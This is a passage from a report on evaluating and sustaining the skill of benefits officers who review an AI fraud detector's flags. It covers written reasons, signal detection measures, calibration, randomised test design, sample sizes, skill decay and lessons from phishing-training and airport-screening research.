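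The doctors had apparently not formed a lasting habit after writing justifications for a year and a half. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' suggestion that the measure had depended on the prompts. An agency should therefore treat a reason box as part of the officer's working tools, like the lock on claims over £5,000, rather than as training she can complete.

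The measures may also have caused harm. HealthLeaders reports that when doctors withheld an antibiotic, 1.41% of patients in practices with both justifications and peer comparison came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.43% in control practices. That is about one extra return visit for every 100 patients. No other combination, including the one with all three measures, had a significantly higher rate, so the difference may be due to chance. But it is also consistent with the prompt sometimes discouraging doctors from prescribing an antibiotic that the patient needed.

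Doctors received $1,200 each for taking part, which may have made them more cooperative than an ordinary workforce. The results also came from health and billing records, so they depended on the diagnosis the doctor entered. A benefits officer who disliked the reason box might likewise learn which category of claim does not trigger it.

### What written reasons leave out

A reader can check only the reasons the officer chose to write down. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges influenced by facts outside the law could use various legal techniques to justify the result. Their opinions would look sound to a reader who didn't know what had influenced the judges.

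Written reasons can also be incomplete without any bias. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, but Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that judges used them anyway and left them out of their written opinions. An officer could similarly confirm a flag because the system recommended it and then write only about the payslips. If an agency's guidance says that "the system said so" is never a sufficient reason, the agency will not see that reason in its records, however often officers rely on it.

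Times and document logs help with this, because the officer doesn't write them herself. If she wrote that the bank statement showed one payment but never opened it, the log will show that she didn't open it. But if she opened the statement and misread it, as some of the Berlin students misread the nitrogen flow, only someone who checks the statement again can find the error.

People also write less when they expect readers to use their words against them. According to the legal website China Justice Observer, some Chinese judges keep their reasoning as short as possible because a longer text exposes more mistakes. If an agency disciplines officers for errors in well-explained decisions but never questions stock phrases, its officers will soon use a lot of them. Supervisors could instead ask officers to complete empty reasons even when the decision was right, and use clear reasons for wrong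 decisions in training.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Some systems require a reason only when the reviewer rejects the recommendation. This makes agreeing quicker than overriding, which gives tired officers with many claims left an incentive to agree. The rule has an apparent rationale, because overrides are less common and more surprising.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action on people's immigration cases. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. EIN, an immigration law site, gives the same account from the Guardian's reporting, and adds that officials who reject a recommendation also have to tick boxes about their reasons.

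These accounts go back to the same training documents, so they don't independently confirm each other. But the documents are the Home Office's own, which makes the claim fairly credible. According to an ICO decision on a freedom of information request, the department said that staff can accept or reject any recommendation and have no targets for doing either. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because one choice can still be more work than the other. The ICO also allowed the department to withhold parts of the material, so outsiders can't examine the whole procedure.

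In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for some of the people affected said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator on 18 August 2025, according to its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. None of this material shows how many recommendations were wrong or how many wrong ones officials accepted.

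The Home Office has a different rule for asylum decisions. Its guidance (2023) requires staff to record the reasons in all cases.

The antibiotic trial shows that requiring reasons for only one of two choices can change what professionals do. Doctors had to justify prescribing antibiotics but not withholding them, and they prescribed less, which the guidelines supported. When officers have to justify only overriding a fraud detector, the same kind of requirement pushes them towards whatever the system recommends, including when it is wrong.

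Requiring written reasons could lead to more wrong decisions if it discourages reviewers from overriding the system. In a hypothetical example, an officer reviews 200 flags, of which 40 are wrong. If she corrects 28 of the wrong flags and wrongly overrides 4 correct ones, 16 cases are decided wrongly. If having to write a reason deters her from making one in four of these overrides, she corrects 21 and wrongly overrides 3, so 22 cases are decided wrongly.

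A less careful colleague also corrects 28 errors but introduces 32, so 44 of his cases end in the wrong decision. The same deterrent would reduce that number only to 43, and seven more honest claimants would lose their money. A one-sided rule helps only if it prevents more bad overrides than good ones.

Requiring written reasons only for overrides also damages the records. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation (a commission error) writes nothing. The agency would accumulate detailed notes on overrides, many of them correct, but have no explanation of the errors it most needs to understand.

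Asking for reasons only when the officer agrees with the AI would push her toward overriding it and might increase wrongful overrides. The fairest design requires the same amount of work for either choice. If writing six lines for every claim would take too long, the agency could ask for the full record on a random tenth of claims, selected before the officer decides, and a short one on the rest.

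### What many records show together

The antibiotic trial also tested the third use of records. In the peer comparison, researchers counted each doctor's inappropriate prescriptions and showed doctors how they compared with the best performers. The comparison did not require doctors to explain their prescriptions.

The effect of peer comparison lasted longer than that of written justifications. Doctors in the peer comparison group prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 4.8% of cases when the trial ended and 6.3% a year later, according to USC Price School. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that, of the three measures, only peer comparison still had doctors doing better than the control group. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that careful prescribing had become part of how these doctors saw themselves.

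*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials on children's prescriptions, similarly found that measures that included accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or digital tools on their own. This comparison is between different trials, which varied in more than the measures they tested.

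Benefits agencies would find peer comparison harder to use. The antibiotic researchers had guidelines that defined an inappropriate prescription, but there is no such standard for override rates. An officer may override more often than her colleagues because she handles claims from employers with poor records. Ranking officers by override rate would mostly teach them to imitate each other. It would be fairer to compare their accuracy on claims for which the agency knows the right answer.

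Records can also reveal changes in the system that individual reviewers miss, provided that officers write down their own view first. Suppose each claim has a yes-or-no answer. Let *h* be the share of claims on which the officer's first view is right, and *a* the share on which the system is right. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so if their errors are unrelated, the share of disagreements, *d*, is

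*d* = *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*).

If the officer is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, they will disagree on 26% of claims. If the system's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on 44%. The agency can also rearrange the formula to estimate the system's accuracy from the disagreements:

*a* = (*h* − *d*) / (2*h* − 1).

With *h* at 0.80 and *d* at 0.44, the estimate is 0.36 ÷ 0.60, or 60%. To calculate it, the agency must know *h* from cases with known answers. The estimate will be too high if the officer and the system tend to misread the same documents. It is unreliable with only ten or twenty claims and becomes useless as *h* approaches 50%.

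The heart-sound experiment suggests why such a count would be useful. Participants' first answers stayed about as accurate as before while the AI got steadily worse, so their disagreements with it should have risen sharply, yet most of them didn't notice the AI's decline. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many cases. A benefits agency can do the same, but only if its software saves the officer's first view. If the software saves only the final decision, every correct view the officer abandoned will look like agreement with the system.

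## Testing whether training cut errors or only raised confidence

To find out whether a course made its officers better at catching wrong flags, an agency has to test them on claims whose right answers it knows and compare them with colleagues who haven't taken the course. Saved first views can show that the agency's system has changed, but not whether the course improved officers' ability to catch wrong flags. Course ratings, quiz scores and override counts are much easier to collect, but all three can rise while decisions get worse.

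### What ratings, quizzes and override counts miss

A course rating records how the course felt, and people tend to assume they have learned material that seemed clear. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) draws on earlier research into study habits to argue that the features students like most in an AI tutor may undermine their learning, because students prefer comfortable methods to effective ones.

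Learners also tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with help that they won't have in the test, according to research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). An officer who has worked through ten files with a trainer beside her may sincerely report that she can spot a double entry, although she has never found one alone.

A quiz tests whether a reviewer remembers the training. She could define a commission error and still confirm a wrong flag that afternoon. Similarly, the nurses in the first Cape Town trial learned more about warning signs, but it was not clear that they called for help more often.

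Override counts at least describe what officers do, but they mix good overrides with bad ones. An officer with 85 overrides may have corrected 80 wrong flags and spoiled 5 right ones, or the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people rely on AI, makes the same criticism of two common measures, how often people agree with an AI and how often they switch to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, and neither do ratings of trust and confidence.

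### More suspicious or more discerning

Once an agency knows the right answers, it can calculate the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers corrected, and the wrongful override rate, which is the share of right outputs that they changed for the worse.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The table shows what its reviewers do with similar batches before and after a course.

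| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Right outputs spoiled, out of 900 | 45 | 115 |
| Total overrides | 85 | 175 |
| Wrong decisions left | 105 | 155 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| Wrongful override rate | 5% | 12.8% |

A manager who looked only at the catch rate would be delighted, and one who counted overrides would see that they had doubled. Yet 50 more cases now end in the wrong decision. (Accepting every output would have left 100 wrong decisions, so by this count the reviewers were already doing slight harm before the course.)

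Signal detection theory explains what happened. *The application of signal detection theory to decision-making in forensic science* recommends it for fields where people must distinguish two kinds of case using imperfect evidence. In this model, each file gives the officer an impression of how wrong the system's output looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some right ones also look bad because of a smudged payslip or an unusual job. She overrides the system whenever her impression passes some threshold.

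Her catch rate can therefore rise for two reasons. She may have become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or she may have lowered her threshold and begun to override on weaker evidence. A measure called sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d prime", separates the two:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate)

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, and a rate of 5% gives −1.64. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. An officer who overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a *d*′ of 0, however many she overrides.

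Before the course, *d*′ is −0.25 − (−1.64), or 1.39. Afterwards it is 0.25 − (−1.14), also 1.39. The reviewers became more suspicious but no better at telling incorrect outputs from correct ones.

If a course instead taught reviewers to read the evidence better, *d*′ might rise to 2.0. With the catch rate again at 60%, reviewers would wrongly override only about 36 right outputs. The total number of wrong decisions would then be 76 instead of 155.

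The formula assumes that the impressions from right and wrong outputs follow bell curves with the same spread, which is only roughly true of real files. It also fails if an officer overrides every wrong output or none of the right ones, because *z* is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total.

Referrals need separate treatment because an officer who refers a claim has neither accepted the output nor changed it. In a test, the agency can ask her, before she passes the file on, whether she thinks the output is wrong. Otherwise, an officer who refers every hard file will appear very accurate because she is judged only on the few easier files she keeps.

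### When extra suspicion is worth its cost

More wrong decisions can still be a good bargain if the agency exchanges serious errors for minor ones. Let *M* be the cost of missing a wrong output and *W* the cost of a wrongful override. The course in the example prevented 20 misses and added 70 wrongful overrides, so it was worthwhile, before counting the cost of the course, if

20 × *M* > 70 × *W*,

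or if a miss costs more than 3.5 times as much as a wrongful override.

If a miss costs £2,000 and a wrongful override £400, the total cost of errors falls from £138,000 to £126,000, even though the number of errors rises. If a wrongful override costs £800 instead, the total rises from £156,000 to £172,000.

The justice system faces the same choice with eyewitnesses, who may identify an innocent person or fail to identify a guilty one. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) use signal detection theory to consider how to balance these errors.

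An agency that wants officers to be more suspicious may not need a course, since a memo telling them to override on weaker evidence might lower their threshold just as well. It therefore makes sense to judge the course mainly by *d*′, and to decide separately how suspicious officers should be, based on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Measuring confidence properly

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the standard definition of perfect calibration: when people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. The simplest measure of a departure from it is

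overconfidence = average confidence − share of decisions that are right.

The reviewers in the example were right on 89.5% of cases before the course and 84.5% afterwards. If their average confidence rose from 88% to 93%, they went from underconfident by 1.5 percentage points to overconfident by 8.5.

Average overconfidence can be zero even when an officer's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. Suppose she is 90% sure of 50 decisions and gets 35 of them right, and is 60% sure of another 50 and gets 40 right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, so her overconfidence is zero. But she was right less often when she felt surer, so if she referred the cases she felt less sure of, she would tend to refer the ones she was more likely to get right.

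To detect this, sort the decisions into groups by stated confidence and measure the gap in each:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of decisions in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The gap is 20 points in both of her groups, so her calibration error is 20 points. A perfectly calibrated officer would score zero.

The simple difference is also a poor way to pick out overconfident individuals, because it depends partly on luck. An officer who is normally right 80% of the time, and knows it, might get 14 of 20 test files right on a bad day and appear overconfident by 10 points, or get 18 right on a good day and appear underconfident. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) rejects such a difference score for this reason in an analysis of how Canadian adults rate their own skills. The problem is smaller when an agency compares the averages of two randomly chosen groups, because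 good and bad days should be about equally common in both.

### Lie-detection training

In *I'm Innocent!*, Kassin and Fong (1999) found that training can raise confidence while making people less accurate. They asked 16 people either to commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting or a computer break-in, or to do something similar but innocent. All of them then denied the crime under interrogation. Forty observers, some of whom had first learned to analyse verbal and nonverbal signs of deception, watched the videotapes and judged who was telling the truth.

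The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgements. They would probably have done well in a quiz on the course, and their written reasons might have impressed a manager.

In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) applied signal detection theory to the same problem. They compared police investigators, students with Kassin and Fong's training, and students without it. Each participant watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime. Neither training nor experience improved people's ability to tell the guilty from the innocent, but both appeared to make people more inclined to judge that a suspect was lying. The same thing happened to the reviewers in the worked example.

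A later study suggests that correcting people's decision threshold does not easily improve their judgement. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) played students and police investigators video or audio recordings of ten prisoners' confessions, half of them false. The students were generally more accurate, while the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe the person was guilty. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that half the confessions were true. This removed the investigators' bias towards guilt but did not make them more accurate.

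Telling officers that one flag in five is wrong might similarly correct their threshold without making them more discerning.

Lie detection is an extreme case because it offers so little evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had no training or special aids. These people classified 47% of lies as lies and 61% of truths as truths, a *d*′ of only about 0.2. A benefit file usually contains better evidence, such as a payslip number, which can settle a question that watching someone's face cannot.

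The content of the course matters as well. According to Matsumoto and colleagues (2012), a review of 11 studies found a modest benefit from lie-detection training, although most of the courses lasted less than an hour or taught signs that had no good evidence behind them. A later review of nine more studies found much larger gains, often from more precise techniques. (A company that sells such training hosts the article.)

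So the police research shows what can happen when a course teaches signs that don't work, not that training in general makes people overconfident. If an agency taught officers that spelling mistakes in a claimant's letter suggest fraud, they would have something to look for in every file and feel surer of themselves, but their decisions could easily get worse.

### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

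Experience with AI may create a similar problem. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. AI assistance improved scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four points.

WBUR (2026) reports that people who knew more about AI tended to be more confident and worse at judging how well they had done. This correlation doesn't show that teaching people about AI causes overconfidence, because confident people may be more likely to learn about AI.

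Asking people how much they know about AI is not a good substitute for testing them. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan a questionnaire about their own AI skills and a multiple-choice test on the same subjects. The correlations between self-ratings and test results ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, one score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

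Zhang and colleagues also grouped the teachers by similar patterns of scores. Among the 186 who had previously studied AI literacy, 75 rated themselves a little above average but scored average or below on the test. There was no such group among the 102 who had not studied it, though 33 of them showed a small gap in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that earlier study goes with more balanced self-assessment. Because the evidence is mixed and the teachers were not randomly assigned, it would be unwise to claim that AI courses make people better or worse at judging themselves.

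*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) measured pupils' behaviour after a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. It compared 76 French pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. The pupils were not told that half of these questions left out important information.

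Pupils who took the workshop rejected 48.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 33.3% in the other group. They also rejected 25.6% of the good ones, compared with 20.8%. These averages give a *d*′ of about 0.62 for the workshop group and 0.38 for the other group, so the workshop may have made pupils somewhat better at telling good questions from incomplete ones. But its effect did not differ significantly between the two types of question, so pupils may only have become more willing to reject any suggestion.

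More encouragingly, when pupils had accepted an incomplete question, those in the workshop group asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop group's final answers were also modestly better. Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict any of these results, so a survey would have been a poor way to identify who worked carefully.

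The study has a weakness that an agency could easily repeat. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If the absent pupils were less diligent than the others, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

### Clinicians who felt surer with an AI

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool rather than a course. The tool suggests a diagnosis and highlights behaviour in a child's medical notes that may indicate autism. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

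They were right in 57.14% of the decisions with the tool and 66.67% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with the tool and 1.09 without. The *p*-value for confidence was .058, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the tool had no effect. It narrowly misses the usual cut-off of .05, although the discussion calls participants "significantly more confident". (The results section also misprints the value as 0.58.)

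Even .058 may be too favourable, because the analysis treats the 84 decisions as independent. Each person made four of them, and someone who is confident about one case is likely to be confident about the next.

When the tool was wrong, the trainees made the wrong decision in all four of their cases, while clinicians who had completed their training were right in four of six. The difference would be worrying if it held up, but it rests on ten decisions. Average confidence was 1.40 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right, so confidence was not a useful sign of the tool's mistakes.

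Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training to reduce automation bias. None of their participants had formal education in AI, so the study can't show whether such training would have helped.

People who make an error with a tool might also have made it without one. In one case, the notes for a child called River still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that River had autism. The tool suggested that River did not, and four of the six people who used it made the wrong decision. Three of the six people who reviewed the notes without the tool were also wrong, so some of those misled by the tool might have missed the sentence anyway.

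### Comparing reviewers with people who had no AI

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to deal with this difficulty. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can order payment by default, but only if the creditor's documents meet certain legal requirements. The study audited 188 such cases from Los Angeles and found that about 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have ordered payment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had such defects, and the court had granted every one.

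The researchers then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and links its recommendation to the relevant passage in the documents. They recruited 66 law students, gave them all the same 80 minutes of training, and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each with or without the assistant. The training, designed with a court attorney, included practice cases.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. But their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (*p* = .17).

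Worledge and colleagues reported separately how often students rejected defective cases and how often they accepted sound ones. For the most serious defects, both rates improved, as the table shows. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases rejected | 73% | 82% |
| Sound cases accepted | 82% | 91% |
| *d*′ | about 1.5 | about 2.3 |

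Students who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more of the sound cases. But only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a serious defect, so the difference in the first row is one case.

Worledge and colleagues also used the group without the assistant to measure over-reliance. They counted the cases in which a student with the assistant followed a wrong recommendation but a student without the assistant got the same requirement right. To measure appropriate reliance, they counted the correct recommendations that helped a student avoid an error that an unassisted student had made. Students sometimes over-relied on the assistant, but they caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice were larger than the losses.

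Comparing one pair of students can't prove that the assistant caused an error, since the two might have disagreed without it. Over many cases, though, the unassisted group shows roughly how often people would have made the same mistakes alone.

A benefits agency can use the same comparison to find out what its course taught. Suppose that officers who see only the file get 80% of a set of claims right, while those who also see the system's wrong flags get 60% right. After a course, the figures might be 90% and 70%. Officers now catch more wrong flags, but the flags still lower their accuracy by 20 points, so the course has made them better at assessing claims without making them better at resisting the system's influence. The agency could be happy with that result, but it should not report that it has reduced automation bias.

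Raees and Papangelis describe another method, which most of the studies they reviewed used. Each person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and can change the decision. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

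If an officer is at first wrong on ten claims that the system gets right, and changes to the system's answer on seven of them, her relative AI reliance is 70%. If she is at first right on eight claims that the system gets wrong, and keeps her answer on four of them, her relative self-reliance is 50%.

This method needs fewer people because each officer serves as her own comparison. But deciding before she sees the AI's advice may change how she treats it, so the method suits agencies whose officers already record a view first. Other agencies would do better with a separate unassisted group.

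The court study's findings don't transfer directly to experienced caseworkers. The students were new to the task and had ten minutes per case, while court attorneys have about four. The students also worked from a checklist, which may have helped both groups. Because everyone took the same 80-minute training, the study measured the effect of the assistant, not of the training. The Lahore trials have the same limitation. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers, so research on professionals is scarce.

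### Setting up a fair test

To test the course itself, the agency should draw lots to decide which half of the officers take it now and which half take it after the test is over. If managers chose who went first, or officers volunteered, the trained group might do better because its members were keener to begin with. The agency should analyse all officers in the group they were drawn for, including those who skipped a session, and follow up with anyone who misses the test.

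Both groups then review the same 50 files in the same week. Ten contain seeded errors and 40 are correct, including some that look wrong at first. None of the files should have appeared in the course, because an officer who recognises a practice case would be answering from memory. At five minutes per file, the review takes a little over four hours, which the agency can split over several days.

The test depends on an accurate answer key. Worledge and colleagues had three trained assistants assess every case independently and took the majority answer. On the least clear-cut requirement, the assistants initially agreed only 88% of the time. If an agency's experts disagree about a file that often, it shouldn't mark an officer wrong based on one expert's opinion.

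After each decision, the officer states how sure she is that it is right, from 50% (a guess, if there are two possible answers) to 100%. She gets no feedback until all testing is finished. The Berlin students learned a lot from a single failure, so feedback after the first test would train the comparison group too.

The agency can also measure reliance by giving some officers from each group the files without the system's output. It should choose these officers at random and include them on top of the numbers below, because they can't contribute to the catch rate.

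### How many officers the test needs

Small tests often miss real effects. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With a 5% significance level, the number of error cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. To detect a rise from 40% to 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95.

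That would be enough if a different officer reviewed each error. If each officer reviews ten, the cases carry less information, because a careful officer will tend to catch most of hers and a careless one will miss most. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one officer's results are. At 0, her result on one error says nothing about the next, and at 1 she catches either all of them or none. The number of cases has to be multiplied by

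1 + (errors per officer − 1) × intraclass correlation.

If each officer reviews ten error cases and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The test then needs about 180 error cases in each group, which means 18 officers per group, or 36 in total.

Giving each officer more files helps less than adding officers. If each officer's files contained 20 errors in total, the agency would still need 14 officers per group, and each would have twice as much to review.

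A test of this size could also miss the harm in the worked example. Suppose the wrongful override rate rises from 5% to 12.8%, and each officer reviews 40 correct outputs with the same correlation of 0.1. The agency would need about 26 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 18 per group, the chance would be about two in three. An agency that found a significant gain in catches and "no significant change" in wrongful overrides might wrongly conclude that the course had no side effects.

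Many offices can't spare 52 reviewers. If only 16 take part, eight in each group, a 20-point rise in the catch rate would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. That is too imprecise to show whether the catch rate rose at all, but several agencies with the same software could run the same test and combine their results.

### Testing again months later

A test the day after the course shows what officers can do while it is fresh, but a second test, perhaps three months later, is needed to show what they have kept. The second test needs new files, and the comparison group must stay untrained until then, so half the officers wait longer for a course that may be useful. If that delay is unacceptable, the agency can shorten the time between tests, but it will learn less about how long the effect lasts.

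If the second set of files is harder than the first, a fall in scores would look like forgetting. To avoid this, half the officers in each group can take set A first and the other half can take set B first.

The agency should decide beforehand what result would justify keeping the course. It might require the trained group to have a higher *d*′ at the second test and a lower total of errors, weighted by how serious it considers misses and wrongful overrides. It has to compare the trained group with the untrained group, because officers' scores may improve between the tests just because they have got used to the format. The untrained group's improvement shows how large that effect is.

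Suppose that three months later the trained officers' *d*′ is no higher than the untrained officers', but the trained officers are still 8 points more confident. They may now refer fewer of the claims they are likely to get wrong. The agency would then have a reason to withdraw the course, even if officers had given it excellent ratings.

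## Keeping errors down after the course

An officer who does well on a test three months after her course may do much worse a year later. By then she may have seen few wrong outputs in her real work, forgotten part of what she learned and taken on a heavier caseload. A clearer screen, a lighter caseload or a different choice of reviewers might prevent more errors than further training would.

### Why trained reviewers get worse

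When errors are rare, reviewers become less willing to override. Suppose the supplier fixes the fraud detector's problem with double-entered wages, and the share of wrong flags falls from one in five to one in fifty. The officer still catches 60% of wrong flags and mistakenly overrides 5% of correct ones. In a month of 200 flags, her correct overrides fall from 24 to about 2, while her mistaken ones rise from 8 to about 10.

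If her supervisor keeps reversing her overrides, she will learn to make fewer of them. She will then override fewer correct decisions, but she will also miss more of the four wrong flags that still arrive each month. Experience may not help her catch them. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake identity documents when fakes are rare, and it recommends training that includes practice and feedback.

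Skills also fade without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combined results from 457 reports, estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without using the skill. They take about 13 months to lose half their gain in speed, so someone may still look fluent after her accuracy has slipped. If a course had raised the officer's catch rate from 40% to 60%, losing half the gain would leave her at 50%.

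That estimate covers skills with a physical component, so it is only a rough guide to reading payslips. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, found that skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, although 88% of their data came from laboratories. The officer reads payslips every day, but if only four flags a month are wrong, she gets little practice at noticing an error.

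Research on health workers gives no single interval for refresher training. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in managing emergency airways declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that few studies set out to measure decay. Most checked retention while evaluating a course, and usually didn't explain the timing of their tests.

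A growing caseload can do more damage than forgetting the training. Suppose the officer has 100 minutes a day for flags, or 2,000 minutes in a month of 20 working days. She can spend 10 minutes on each flag if there are 200, but only 5 if there are 400. If opening the claim and reading the flag takes two minutes, and writing the record takes another two, she has six minutes left to check the evidence at the lower caseload and one minute at the higher. Doubling her caseload therefore cuts her checking time per claim by five-sixths, and a refresher on payslips won't restore that time.

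Long sessions may also lead to errors. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport security screeners whose detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when their workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. The EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Officers read documents at their own pace, so an agency would have to find out for itself when they begin to tire.

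### What repeated training achieved against phishing

Researchers have run large workplace trials of repeated training on phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employees have to spot an occasional phishing email among many good ones, much as the officer has to spot an occasional wrong flag.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test. In four groups, they then immediately saw a training page, while in the fifth they saw only an error message.

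The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The difference was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it would have seen a large drop in clicks even if the course had no effect.

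Employees also had to complete a security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they failed.

The effect was probably small partly because people hardly looked at the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of failing than those who had opened one without finishing it. The exercise may have helped them, or people who finish exercises may be more careful anyway.

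An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), was even less encouraging. Lain and colleagues gave half the participants a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), warns that phishing training can cause misunderstandings and overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, training slightly reduced failures in that study, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again. The reduction may therefore have come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

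A benefits agency should expect small effects from refreshers that officers can click away between claims. The phishing results are weaker evidence about half an hour of supervised practice, because few of the hospital's staff had it. They also don't show how many genuine emails people deleted, the equivalent of wrongful overrides.

Officers might take a refresher every three months, during working time, with eight new files and feedback after the last one. Four files could contain a wrong output, and the other four a correct output that looks suspicious. Every officer should attend, including those who have made no known mistakes. At UC San Diego Health, only employees who clicked on a fake email received training that month, yet hundreds who had avoided seven fake emails clicked on the eighth.

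### Planting errors in live work

Airports give screeners regular practice while they work. Software projects a picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), screeners then see a message showing whether they found or missed the planted image. They also get a message if they raise the alarm over a bag without one.

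This makes threats appear on the screen more often and gives screeners feedback they would almost never get from real threats. It is harder to establish that the method helps them find real bombs, because so few pass through an airport.

The passenger's bag is never at risk, because the gun exists only in the picture. A benefits agency has to be more careful, because if it changed the system's output on a real claim and forgot to change it back, the claimant could lose her rent money. It is safer to invent a claimant by changing the names, dates and sums in a closed case. The software should block all payments and letters on the invented claim, and someone should test the block before the first invented claim goes out.

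The officer also has to be able to check and refer the planted claim as she would a real one. If she phones the employer, the number should reach the trainer. If she refers the claim, the referral should also go to the trainer, so that an investigator doesn't spend time on a fictitious person. The agency should keep these claims out of its statistics and out of any data the supplier uses to improve the detector.

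The phishing trial did not go entirely to plan. In two months, an email filter quarantined nearly all the fake messages meant for one untrained group. In two early months, Microsoft's software may have opened some of the links itself, so the researchers removed any clicks that came from Microsoft.

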